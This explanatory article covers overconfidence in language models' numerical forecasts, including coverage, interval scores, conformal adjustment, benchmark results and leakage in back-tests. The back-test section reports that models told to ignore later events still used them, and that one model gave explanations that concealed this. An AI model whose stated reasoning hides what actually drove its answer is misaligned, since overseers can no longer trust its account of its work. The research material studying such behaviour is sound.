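# Overconfidence in language models' numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence

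## What an overconfident forecast number is

Large language models, the computer programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text of their own. People sometimes use these assistants to estimate quantities, including some about artificial intelligence itself. A manager drawing up a budget, for example, might ask what share of firms in the country will use AI next year. A numerical answer is overconfident when it is given with more certainty than the results later justify. A forecast can be wrong without being overconfident, and overconfidence doesn't necessarily involve optimism about AI.

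A forecast of the share of firms that will use AI can take several forms. A point forecast is a single best estimate, such as 35%. A prediction interval is a range with a probability attached, such as a 90% chance that the share will lie between 30% and 40%. Quantiles add detail by giving values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, and a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered pandemic forecasts from many research groups, asked each team for a median and eleven intervals, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. A forecast can also give the probability that the outcome will exceed a fixed value, such as the chance that more than 25% of firms will use AI.

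A point forecast includes no statement of certainty, so it can be very wrong without being overconfident in the strict sense. Models often give a range unprompted. For example, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answer a question about Montreal's population in 2027 with one. A range with no probability attached is still hard to score, because "30 to 40%" could mean that the true value has an even chance of falling inside the range or that it is nearly certain to.

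### Wrong centre, narrow range, wrong question

A model's point forecasts have a directional bias if they are too high or too low on average, whatever the intervals around them. Suppose a model always forecasts AI adoption of 30%, with a 90% interval from 15% to 45%, and the outcomes are always near 22%. Its forecasts are biased upward by about eight percentage points, but they are not overconfident, because the outcomes fall inside the intervals.

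Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow. A model whose forecasts are too high about as often as too low has no bias, but if its 90% intervals are six points wide and outcomes typically fall eight points from the centre, most of those intervals will still miss the outcome.

A model can also answer a different question from the one the user asked. The manager may mean firms that use AI to produce goods or services, while the model's figure covers firms where at least one employee has opened a chatbot. The figure could be accurate, and its range reasonable, for the quantity it describes. Anyone who scores it against the manager's quantity will record an upward bias, but widening the range would not address the mismatch. Scorers can also get the outcome wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5%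 for an automated search system that looked up the outcomes of forecasting questions.

Psychologists had to make a similar distinction for human judgment. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers used "overconfidence" to mean overestimation (thinking one did better than one did), overplacement (wrongly thinking oneself better than others) and overprecision (a spread of belief narrower than reality warrants). An overconfident forecast interval is overprecise. The paper also found that the most popular test of overconfidence does not separate overestimation from overprecision. In that test, people answer a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then say how sure they are. Someone who is too sure has overrated both their performance and the precision of their knowledge. Questions with numerical answers avoid this problem, because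 a person can be far too sure that a number is low.

If 22% of firms turn out to use AI, a 90% interval of 8–12% is as overconfident as one of 32–36%, because both are four percentage points wide and miss by ten. A forecast can therefore sound cautious and still be overconfident. The reference-work entry *Overconfidence* warns against treating the term as a synonym for optimism.

### Coverage and calibration

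Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome, so 90% intervals should have about 90% coverage. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% intervals, for questions such as the length of the Nile, contain the right answer less than half the time. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) plot the stated confidence level against the observed coverage. Intervals are too narrow at points below the diagonal and too wide at points above it. Language models mostly fall below the diagonal, and the best of the eleven that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached 79.1% coverage against a target of 90%.

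Low coverage can result from an interval that is off-centre or too narrow, and the coverage figure alone doesn't show which. If outcomes are normally distributed, a 90% interval of the right width but centred one standard deviation too high will contain about 74% of them. So will a correctly centred interval with only about two thirds of the right width. Both forecasters are overconfident by results, but the first needs to move the centre and the second needs to widen the interval. The location of the misses distinguishes the two errors. About 26% of outcomes fall below the shifted interval and less than 1% above it, while about 13% fall on each side of the narrow one. Bracher and colleagues suggest separate penalties for overprediction and underprediction, which can reveal a shifted centre.

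Coverage is one case of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things happen. Among all events to which a model gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. The usual summary for question-answering tests is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, drop its sign, and average the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

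ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m. Dropping the sign has a cost. Imagine 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 40 are right. Each group is 20 points off, so the ECE is 20 points, yet average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%. The model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy. In the invented case it is zero; across their own tests it averaged nine points.

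A forecast can also be well calibrated but useless. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners, including the eventual pope, 10% each and the other 95 about 0.5% each. This forecaster's calibration looks worse because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the stated 10%.

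### The interval score

Coverage has the same weakness, since a range from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses. The interval score, or Winkler score, deals with this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 90% interval [l, u] and an outcome x:

score = (u − l) + 20 × (the distance by which x falls outside the interval)

Lower is better, and an outcome inside the interval adds nothing to the width. In an invented case where 22% of firms turn out to use AI, the scores, in percentage points, are these:

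| 90% interval | Width | Distance outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | 10 | 8 | 170 |
| 15–45% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 8–12% | 4 | 10 | 204 |
| 32–36% | 4 | 10 | 204 |
| 20–24% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0–100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The interval 30–40% scores worse than admitting complete ignorance. The interval 15–45% scores well even though its centre is eight points too high. A narrow forecast that proves right scores best.

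The factor of 20 follows from the 90% level. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of the interval by a tiny amount. The extra width adds that amount to the penalty, but if the outcome lies above the upper end, the penalty for missing falls by 20 times as much. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds one in 20. The same reasoning holds at the lower end, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the 90% interval that matches their beliefs, with a 5% chance left on each side. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". In general the factor is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the interval, so it is 10 for an 80% interval and 200 for a 99% one. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasts that uses 80% intervals, says the score penalizes "cowardice" (ranges too wide) and "recklessness"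 (tight ranges that miss).

The score is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so in an average, a question about billions of dollars would outweigh one about percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the interval and the outcome first, so that the score depends on ratios instead of differences. With an outcome of 22%, the intervals 8–12% and 32–36% both score 204 on the plain scale. With natural logarithms, the low interval scores about 12.5 and the high one about 7.6, because 22 is 1.8 times 12 while 32 is only 1.5 times 22. For quantities that can double in a year, the choice of scale can determine whether the score penalizes underestimates or overestimates more heavily.

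### Why one miss proves little

On average, one in ten of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals misses the true value. In a set of ten intervals, two or more misses happen by chance about 26% of the time. In a set of a hundred, twenty or more misses would happen by chance only about once in 500 sets, so a test of that size can provide evidence of overconfidence.

That arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent, which questions about the same year seldom are. Paleka and colleagues give the 2024 US presidential election as an example of one event that affects the answers to many political and economic questions about 2025. A single recession could make forecasts of AI adoption, AI salaries and chip sales for the same year all miss, and a hundred misses might then count as little more than one independent miss. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate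 periods, each with its own starting date.

The size of a miss also gives some information. If a 90% interval of 30–40% represented a bell curve, an outcome as low as 22% would have had a chance of roughly one in 100,000, which would be strong evidence against the forecast. But the interval doesn't specify how the remaining 10% of the probability is distributed, and the forecaster's distribution may have had a long lower tail.

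### Cutoffs, back-tests and a model's own domain

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text covers little or nothing. Developers publish these dates, but Paleka and colleagues treat them as guidelines rather than guarantees. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models' knowledge of dated events, found that reliable knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023. It lists the model's declared cutoff as July 2024, while the model, when asked, gave September 2021. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes such gaps partly to web crawls that contain text from earlier dates than the crawl itself. Old knowledge lowers the centre of a forecast for a fast-growing quantity, but it produces overconfidence only if the forecast's range doesn't allow for the missing months.

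The cleanest test of a forecast is to wait for the outcome, but that can take years, so researchers often run back-tests, in which they ask a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. The model's training text may already contain the answers, and comparing scores before and after the training cutoff does not settle whether it does. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that auditors usually read as leakage, because they had fresher knowledge of the months just after their training ended. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leaked answers from legitimate recent knowledge and skill. Doing so takes outside information, such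 as a reliable cutoff date or a comparable model known to be free of leakage. In their mathematical model, a forecast that leakage moves halfway from its original value to the true outcome gains three quarters of the improvement that full memorisation would bring. Because leakage makes a model's forecasts look better, it is a poor explanation for low coverage in a back-test.

Questions about when AI will reach some milestone are also prone to what Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. If a researcher can grade the question "Will a model reach this score before 2030?" in 2026, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030. A model that recognises that it is being tested can therefore answer correctly without forecasting anything.

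After a base model has learned from text to continue a passage, developers train it further to answer questions as an assistant. This stage, called post-training, can affect how the model expresses certainty, and the data used for it can include news from after the published cutoff.

A model's own domain covers AI's capabilities, adoption and economic value, as well as the model's own work. Forecasts in this domain include when a system will reach a benchmark score, the share of firms using AI, the pay of AI engineers, and how long the model itself will need for a programming task. Coverage and the interval score work the same way here as in any other domain. A model that gives a narrow range for AI adoption may give equally narrow ranges for the silver market, so testing whether AI is a special case requires asking the same model comparable questions from other fields.

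## Tests of prediction intervals on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence on language models' ranges comes from general questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania or how large this year's silver shortage will be. The testers already have the answers, so they can directly measure how often the ranges contain them.

### Estimates to the nearest power of ten

Epstein and colleagues built a question set called FermiEval from practice questions for the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of something that few people would know offhand. In FermiEval, each estimate is rounded to a power of ten, and the answer is the exponent. For example, it would take about 10^13 pennies to cover Pennsylvania, so the answer is 13. The set has 500 training questions and 500 test questions, covering physics, biology, chemistry,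 earth science and everyday life.

The researchers prompted the model to act as a careful estimator and end its reply with two whole numbers, L and U, giving the range 10^L to 10^U. They asked for ranges at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. A model could give the same number twice if it was sure enough of a single power of ten. The format makes it easy to express doubt, because a range with L = 10 and U = 16 already spans a factor of a million.

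On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time, and the stated confidence level made little difference. For example, intervals from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, contained 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The other commercial models, from Anthropic and xAI, were also small and inexpensive, so the 65% figure may not hold for the leading models of 2026. The questions come from a public online repository, but any leaked answers would have raised these percentages.

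### Why a higher confidence level barely widens the range

Epstein and colleagues offer a hypothesis that they call the perception tunnel. Suppose that a model's knowledge supports some probability distribution over the possible answers. Each time someone asks the question, the model works from only one continuous slice of that distribution, which holds a share β of the probability and lies at a random position. The model treats this slice as if it were the whole distribution. For a 99% interval, it gives the middle 99% of the slice. If the full distribution is correct, then

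coverage = β × (1 − α)

where α is again the probability left outside the interval. With β = 0.65, this gives coverage of 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at the 95% level and 64.4% at the 99% level, close to GPT-4o-mini's results. Coverage can never rise above β, however high the stated confidence, because the model leaves out everything beyond the slice.

The close fit is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a model whose intervals didn't depend on the confidence level would produce the same flat results. A better test would be to ask the same question many times, which should produce scattered intervals if the slice moves each time. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their hypothesis, the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends would converge on the 5% and 95% quantiles of the full distribution, whatever the value of β. They report no experiment testing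 this, and they dropped a related method because repeated queries cost too much. Even if repeated sampling worked, it would recover only the distribution that the model's knowledge supports, which could have the wrong centre.

Another of their experiments suggests that models' written ranges understate their uncertainty. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to reply with a single whole number and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible reply. Ranges built from these probabilities contained more of the answers than the written ranges did, with coverage of 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but got worse at the 90% level, from 27.9 to 33.3.

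### Widening ranges to match past misses

A tester who knows how far a model's past ranges missed can widen its new ones to match. Statisticians call this conformal adjustment. It leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike the training methods that a later section covers. The version that Epstein and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Collect the model's intervals for n questions with known answers.
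2. For each question, measure how far the answer lies outside the interval. If the answer is inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For every new question, lower the bottom of the interval by q and raise the top by q.

Suppose the manager from the earlier example has 19 of a model's past forecasts of AI adoption and wants reliable 90% intervals. The formula gives position 18, so q is the second-largest of the 19 distances. If that distance is nine percentage points, a new interval of 30–40% becomes 21–49%. Higher confidence levels need more past questions, with a minimum of nine for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval.

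The adjusted intervals have coverage of at least 1 − α on average, provided that the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee doesn't apply to each question separately. Every interval grows by the same amount, so the intervals for easy questions become wider than necessary. The method also moves both ends of each interval when the forecasts are biased in one direction, even though only the lower end needs to move if a model's forecasts are always too high.

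On FermiEval, conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the stated level for all the commercial models. Epstein and colleagues report a 54% fall in the interval score, which matches GPT-4o-mini's result for 99% intervals. Across three models, the score fell by an average of 59% for 99% intervals, 28% for 95% intervals and 25% for 90% intervals. The gain is largest for 99% intervals because the score penalizes misses most heavily at that level.

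Forecasts about AI may not meet the exchangeability condition. A correction based on a model's misses in years when adoption rose slowly would be too small for a year when adoption jumped.

### Forecasts of real events

Fermi questions test estimation, and a model could in principle work out the answers from what it already knows. Qin and Andriushchenko tested forecasting with QuantSightBench, a benchmark of 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, whose outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026. For example, models had to forecast the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. To keep the answers out of the models' training text, the researchers used only models with a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025.

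The model was asked for 90% intervals in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, it received only the question. In the context-grounded setting, it also received a short background text. In the agentic setting, it could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 as often as it chose before answering. In this setting, it was also instructed to use wide intervals if it found nothing relevant.

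Eight of the eleven models had these results in the agentic setting, and the other three also fell short of 90%:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 independent questions, a figure of 79.1% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The true error is somewhat larger because questions about the same five months are not fully independent, but the shortfall is real even for the best model. The differences between neighbouring models in the table are too small to rank them. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company.

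Some of the questions may have been easier than real forecasts. One sample question was how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments had settled on $300 billion at the UN climate summit in November 2024, so a model could recall the answer. The researchers filtered out questions that needed only factual recall, but any that remained would have raised coverage.

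The interval scores, where lower is better, were also poor. On the logarithmic scale, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.00. If the logarithms are natural, a forecaster whose ranges always contained the answer would also score 7 by making the top of each range about 1,100 times the bottom. A few enormous misses probably account for much of these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both low coverage and a high score, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to wide ranges that still missed the answer.

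That result suggests that some of the misses came from badly placed centres. *CausalDS* (2026) gives an idea of how often intervals miss because they are badly centred and how often because they are too narrow. In its tests, AI agents analyse data, estimate how strongly one thing affects another, and give a 95% interval for the effect. The testers know the true effect from the causal model behind the data. Every model's intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In 72.5% of the misses, both the agent's best estimate and the midpoint of its interval were within 25% of the true value, so the main problem was that the intervals were too narrow. The 25% limit is fairly generous, since an estimate anywhere from 16.5% to 27.5% would count as well centred for a true value of 22%. The agents were also analysing data they had been given, and forecasts of future events may be badly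 centred more often.

### Evidence, reasoning effort and large numbers

If models gave narrow ranges only because they lacked information, giving them evidence should solve the problem. In QuantSightBench, adding the background text to the question generally improved both coverage and the interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko report that search brought further gains, which were largest for open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. The leading commercial models gained less.

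In the published figures, two of those commercial models had lower coverage with search. GPT-5.1 reached 76.0–78.4% with the background text alone, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 74.6% with search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.9–72.7% with the background text and 68.0% with search. One possible reason is that a model which finds a recent figure in the news narrows its range too much around that figure, but the paper doesn't test this. Coverage was also lower on questions where models searched more, falling from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five. The researchers suggest that harder questions led to more searching, which seems more likely than the searches themselves lowering coverage.

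The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. In QuantSightBench it usually helped. Going from low to high effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65.4% to 72.6% and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 63.1% to 65.0%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort and worst at high effort. The subtitle of *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which asks models for an estimate and a 95% interval, gives a similarly mixed result, "Model Size Helps, Extra 'Reasoning' Doesn't Always". Epstein and colleagues argue that a model which writes out one chain of reasoning then treats the assumptions in it as settled, so its range leaves out answers that other chains would have reached. More reasoning might therefore make ranges too narrow.

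Coverage also depends on the wording of the request. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% target from the prompt, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that when someone asks one of these models for "a range", about one outcome in three will fall outside it. The drop isn't evidence of greater overconfidence, because these ranges had no stated level. When the prompt specified a level of 80%, 90% or 95%, the models widened their intervals as the level rose, unlike the models in FermiEval, but the gap between stated and actual coverage still grew.

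Coverage was much lower for large quantities. When the true value lay between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. For values above 100,000, most models had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%. The models tended to give wider ranges, relative to the size of the quantity, on questions where their estimates were further off, but not wide enough to make up for the larger errors.

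Part of this decline may come from sorting the questions by their outcomes. Values that turn out higher than expected are more likely to end up in the top group, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss more often there. Sorting by the size of the forecast would avoid the problem. The results also don't show whether the outcomes fell above or below the ranges, a question the growth-curve tests in the next section address.

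Many AI quantities, such as spending on data centres and numbers of users, are large and would fall in the groups with the lowest coverage. Adoption rates are small numbers, but several models also had poor interval scores for values between 0 and 1, which are often rates or proportions.

### Scoring confidence against a human crowd

Each question has only one outcome, so a tester can't tell from it how wide a reasonable range would have been. Testers can instead compare the model's confidence with that of human forecasters. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected about 2,250 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people post and update probability forecasts. Of these, 349 ask for a quantity, such as how many spacecraft will land on the moon in a given year.

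The researchers tested small models that are now old, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. Each model gave a single number, with no range. The researchers calculated a confidence between 0 and 1 from the probabilities the model assigned to the text of its answer. They had first asked the models to state their confidence, but most gave too few usable figures or gave inconsistent ones.

To score a quantity question, the researchers turn the model's answer and confidence C into a bell curve centred on the answer, with a standard deviation of 20 − 19C. The final score measures the gap between this curve and a second one, which is centred on the true outcome and has a width based on the crowd's confidence. The crowd's confidence depends on how much probability density the forecasters placed at the true outcome, relative to an even spread over the allowed range. Nine times as much density counts as a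 confidence of 0.75, and no better than an even spread counts as 0.5.

When the crowd is the standard, a model scores well if it is as confident as the human forecasters were, even if they were too confident. A model that is justifiably more confident than the crowd scores worse. Yuan and colleagues also use the crowd's last forecast before the question resolved, when the forecasters had often seen most of the relevant news. GPT-2's training text ended in 2017, so a GPT-2 model that matched the crowd's confidence would have been overconfident given the information it was trained on.

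Another problem is that the formula for the width does not account for the scale of the quantity. A confidence of 0.5 always gives a standard deviation of 10.5, which is very large for a count of moon landings, where the true answer was 3, and negligible for a quantity in the millions. The published results suggest that confidence hardly affected the scores. For all thirteen models, the calibration score on quantity questions was within 0.03 of the score for absolute error, which does not depend on confidence. The results are therefore mainly evidence that the models' estimates were far from the outcomes, and they are weak evidence about overconfidence.

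### Back-tests and remembered outcomes

Researchers who run back-tests often try to prevent leakage by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used forecasts of the US economy to check whether models can follow that instruction.

The first test uses a pair of prompts. One tells the model that today is 15 May 2005, gives the current US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It forbids using any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. The other prompt contains the same figures and prohibition but says that today is 15 February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction would have no information about either date beyond those figures, so its forecasts should be the same. If they differ, the model may be using its memory of what happened after 2002,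 which economists call lookahead bias.

The second test allows the model to use knowledge up to the forecast date. A model forecasting from May 2005 may draw on everything it has read about the economy of early 2005. It has no such background for dates well after its training, such as 2030, so a back-test can make its future forecasts look better than they will be. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. The second test can isolate this bias only if the model has passed the first test.

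They ran both tests on three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. For each of 80 starting dates between 2005 and 2025, they collected forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth, 100 with the real date and 100 with the fake one. All three models failed both tests on all three quantities, with differences much too large to be due to chance. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

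The figures for November 2008 show how this happened. When the models saw the real date, they generally read the figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts, but when they saw the fake date, they put more weight on the risk of inflation. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events that the prompt had told it to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually gave an explanation that would have seemed reasonable to someone who didn't know about later events, so reading a model's explanations is not a reliable way to catch the problem. In another case, Qwen3 was told to forecast from August 2008 but mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

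Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a date can affect a forecast for other reasons. To check this, they changed only the future date in the prompt, and most of the differences were much smaller. Exceptions included Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the time of year. The tests also don't measure how much memory improves a model's accuracy, and they use single-number forecasts instead of intervals.

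The same problem would affect a back-test that asked for AI adoption in 2024 "as of 2022". The training data of a model trained in 2025 would cover the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the investment that followed, and instructing the model to ignore them might not work. QuantSightBench instead uses outcomes from after the models' documented cutoffs, although those dates are uncertain.

### Results for AI and technology questions

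FermiEval and QuantSightBench provide good evidence that language models' ranges are too narrow in general, but neither was designed to test whether the ranges are worse for questions about AI. FermiEval has no AI category. QuantSightBench has 258 questions under "Business, Finance & Technology", which would include both a company's quarterly profits and its AI spending. Qin and Andriushchenko don't report coverage for that category or any other. Yuan and colleagues label AI separately, but only 27 of their quantity questions have that label, and they give no separate results for them.

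A breakdown by subject would help only if there were enough AI questions. If a model's true coverage is 75%, its measured coverage on 27 independent questions would fall within about 16 percentage points of that figure 95% of the time, so only a very large difference between AI and other subjects would be visible. With 258 questions, the margin would shrink to about five points.

Questions about chip sales and data-centre spending would probably have low coverage simply because the numbers are large. The comparison questions should therefore be about equally large and fast-growing quantities in other industries, over the same forecasting period.

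## Tests on growth curves and simulated companies

Many forecasts about AI start from a few early, rising figures, and the forecaster has to judge how long the rise will last. Researchers have given language models similar problems involving epidemics, prices, a strategy game and simulated companies.

### Early growth and the unknown ceiling

Suppose that the share of firms using AI in some country rises from 5% to 10% in a year. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 20%, 40% and 80% over the next three years. The doubling after that would give 160%, which is impossible, so growth has to slow at some point. Forecasters often describe such a process with a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

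y(t) = K / (1 + A × e^(−rt))

Here y(t) is the adoption rate after t years, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and A sets the starting level. If the ceiling is 40% and adoption rises from 5% to 10% in the first year, then A = 7 and e^(−r) = 3/7. The table shows the results for this ceiling and four alternatives.

| Ceiling | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 19.3% |
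| 40% | 17.5% | 25.8% | 32.4% |
| 80% | 18.8% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| 100% | 19.0% | 33.1% | 51.1% |
| None (continued doubling) | 20.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

All five curves pass through the two known figures. In year 2 they are within five percentage points of each other, but by year 4 they range from 19% to 80%.

Another year of data helps surprisingly little. With these two starting figures, the formula for year 2 simplifies to 20 − 100/K, where K is the ceiling and both are in percent. Suppose a survey then finds that 18% of firms use AI, give or take one percentage point. A true figure of 17% implies a ceiling of 33%, 18% implies 50%, and 19% implies 100%.

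The same problem appears in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), where estimating the ceiling of an artificial logistic curve from its early and middle parts gave an extremely wide range of possible values. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some forecasters say no estimate of the final level is trustworthy before the curve's midpoint.

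Even a good fit to the early data can give "spurious certainty", as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) puts it, because the real process may not be logistic. In the paper's example of technology adoption, the early figures may contain no information about the ceiling if early adopters differ from later ones.

A sensible 90% interval for year 4 would therefore be wide. If the outcome is 32.4%, the interval score is 61 for an interval of 19–80% and 772 for an interval of 70–90%, which is based on continued doubling.

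### A strategy game and artificial epidemics

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse. For each quantity, they asked for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, so the outer two form an 80% interval. They scored each forecast with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the whole forecast distribution is from the outcome, in the units of the quantity.

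They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. The correlation ranges from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

Their first set of questions comes from the benchmark in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It uses Freeciv, a computer game in which rival civilisations found cities, collect money and fight wars. A language model receives a written report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, the size of a civilisation's treasury 30 to 210 turns later. The games are newly generated, so no model can have memorised the results. The nine models that Lee and colleagues checked made almost no mistakes on questions whose answers were in the report, so misreading the report is unlikely to explain their forecasting errors.

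For forecasts 30 turns ahead, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.67. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The reversal appeared for the four quantities that can collapse (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), although only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. It didn't appear for the number of technologies, which can't fall, or for a civilisation's overall score. The numerical questions came from only 11 game worlds, and events in one game affect several civilisations at once, so the 2,310 questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

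To find out which feature of the game caused the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics from a standard model of infection, in which cases grow almost exponentially at first. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention cuts transmission by 30–70%. The language models received the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62.

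The researchers also made a control set of series that grew in a straight line before a similar sudden drop. More capable models did better on these series (+0.61), and even more so when the drop was permanent (+0.70). A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't produce the reversal, which requires very fast growth followed by a change of direction.

The experiment has no set of series in which fast growth continues. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend would do well on such series. The results show how badly extrapolation performs when growth always ends, but not how much weight a forecaster should give to the possibility that it will end.

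### Disease, house prices and inflation

Merrill and colleagues repeated the test on real data, again without telling the models what the numbers were:

| Data | Number of series | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months after December 2005 | 19 urban areas | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices during hyperinflation | 12 episodes | −0.59 |
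| US measles cases, 16 weeks ahead | 1,339 state seasons | −0.42 |
| Recent US influenza cases | 50 regional seasons | +0.14 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the growth had ended. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable state season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The influenza result is too close to zero to show an effect in either direction. Merrill and colleagues suggest that influenza cases didn't grow explosively enough to cause the problem.

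Most of these runs used the lowest reasoning setting. Letting three leading models reason at length on a smaller set of measles series made little difference to their forecasts 16 and 20 weeks ahead. A warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it weakened the effect for house prices.

Telling the models what they were forecasting had mixed results. When the prompt named the country and the starting date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. This may be partly leakage, because the models' training text covered the pandemic. But leakage should also have improved the results for hyperinflation, and they did not improve. Four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly what had been happening in those economies.

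For example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the figures for Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985–1989. It mentioned that currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

### Wider ranges with worse scores

To see which part of the forecasts went wrong, Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately with the pinball loss. For a 90% quantile q and an outcome x, the penalty is:

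0.9 × (x − q) if the outcome is above q

0.1 × (q − x) if the outcome is below q

An outcome should fall above this quantile only one time in ten, so the penalty per unit of error is nine times as large when the outcome is above the quantile as when it is below.

In the game, more capable models had better 90% quantiles at 30 turns (+0.78) and worse ones at 210 turns (−0.57). The measles forecasts followed the same pattern. In both cases, results for the 10% quantile changed much less. Merrill and colleagues conclude that more capable models detect the growth and push the upper end of the range too high, while the lower end stays where it was.

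The detailed results suggest that more capable models are less overconfident, although the previous result could suggest the opposite. In the game, more capable models gave much wider ranges (a correlation of +0.73 between capability and width). Outcomes exceeded the 90% quantile far more often than the intended one time in ten. On average across the models, 61% of outcomes at 210 turns fell below it for the four quantities that can collapse, and 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90%.

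These figures also limit coverage, because any outcome inside an 80% interval must be below its upper end. On average, the 80% intervals contained at most 61% of outcomes in the game and 21% for measles. The intervals were far too narrow or badly placed, and more capable models had less of this problem at the upper end.

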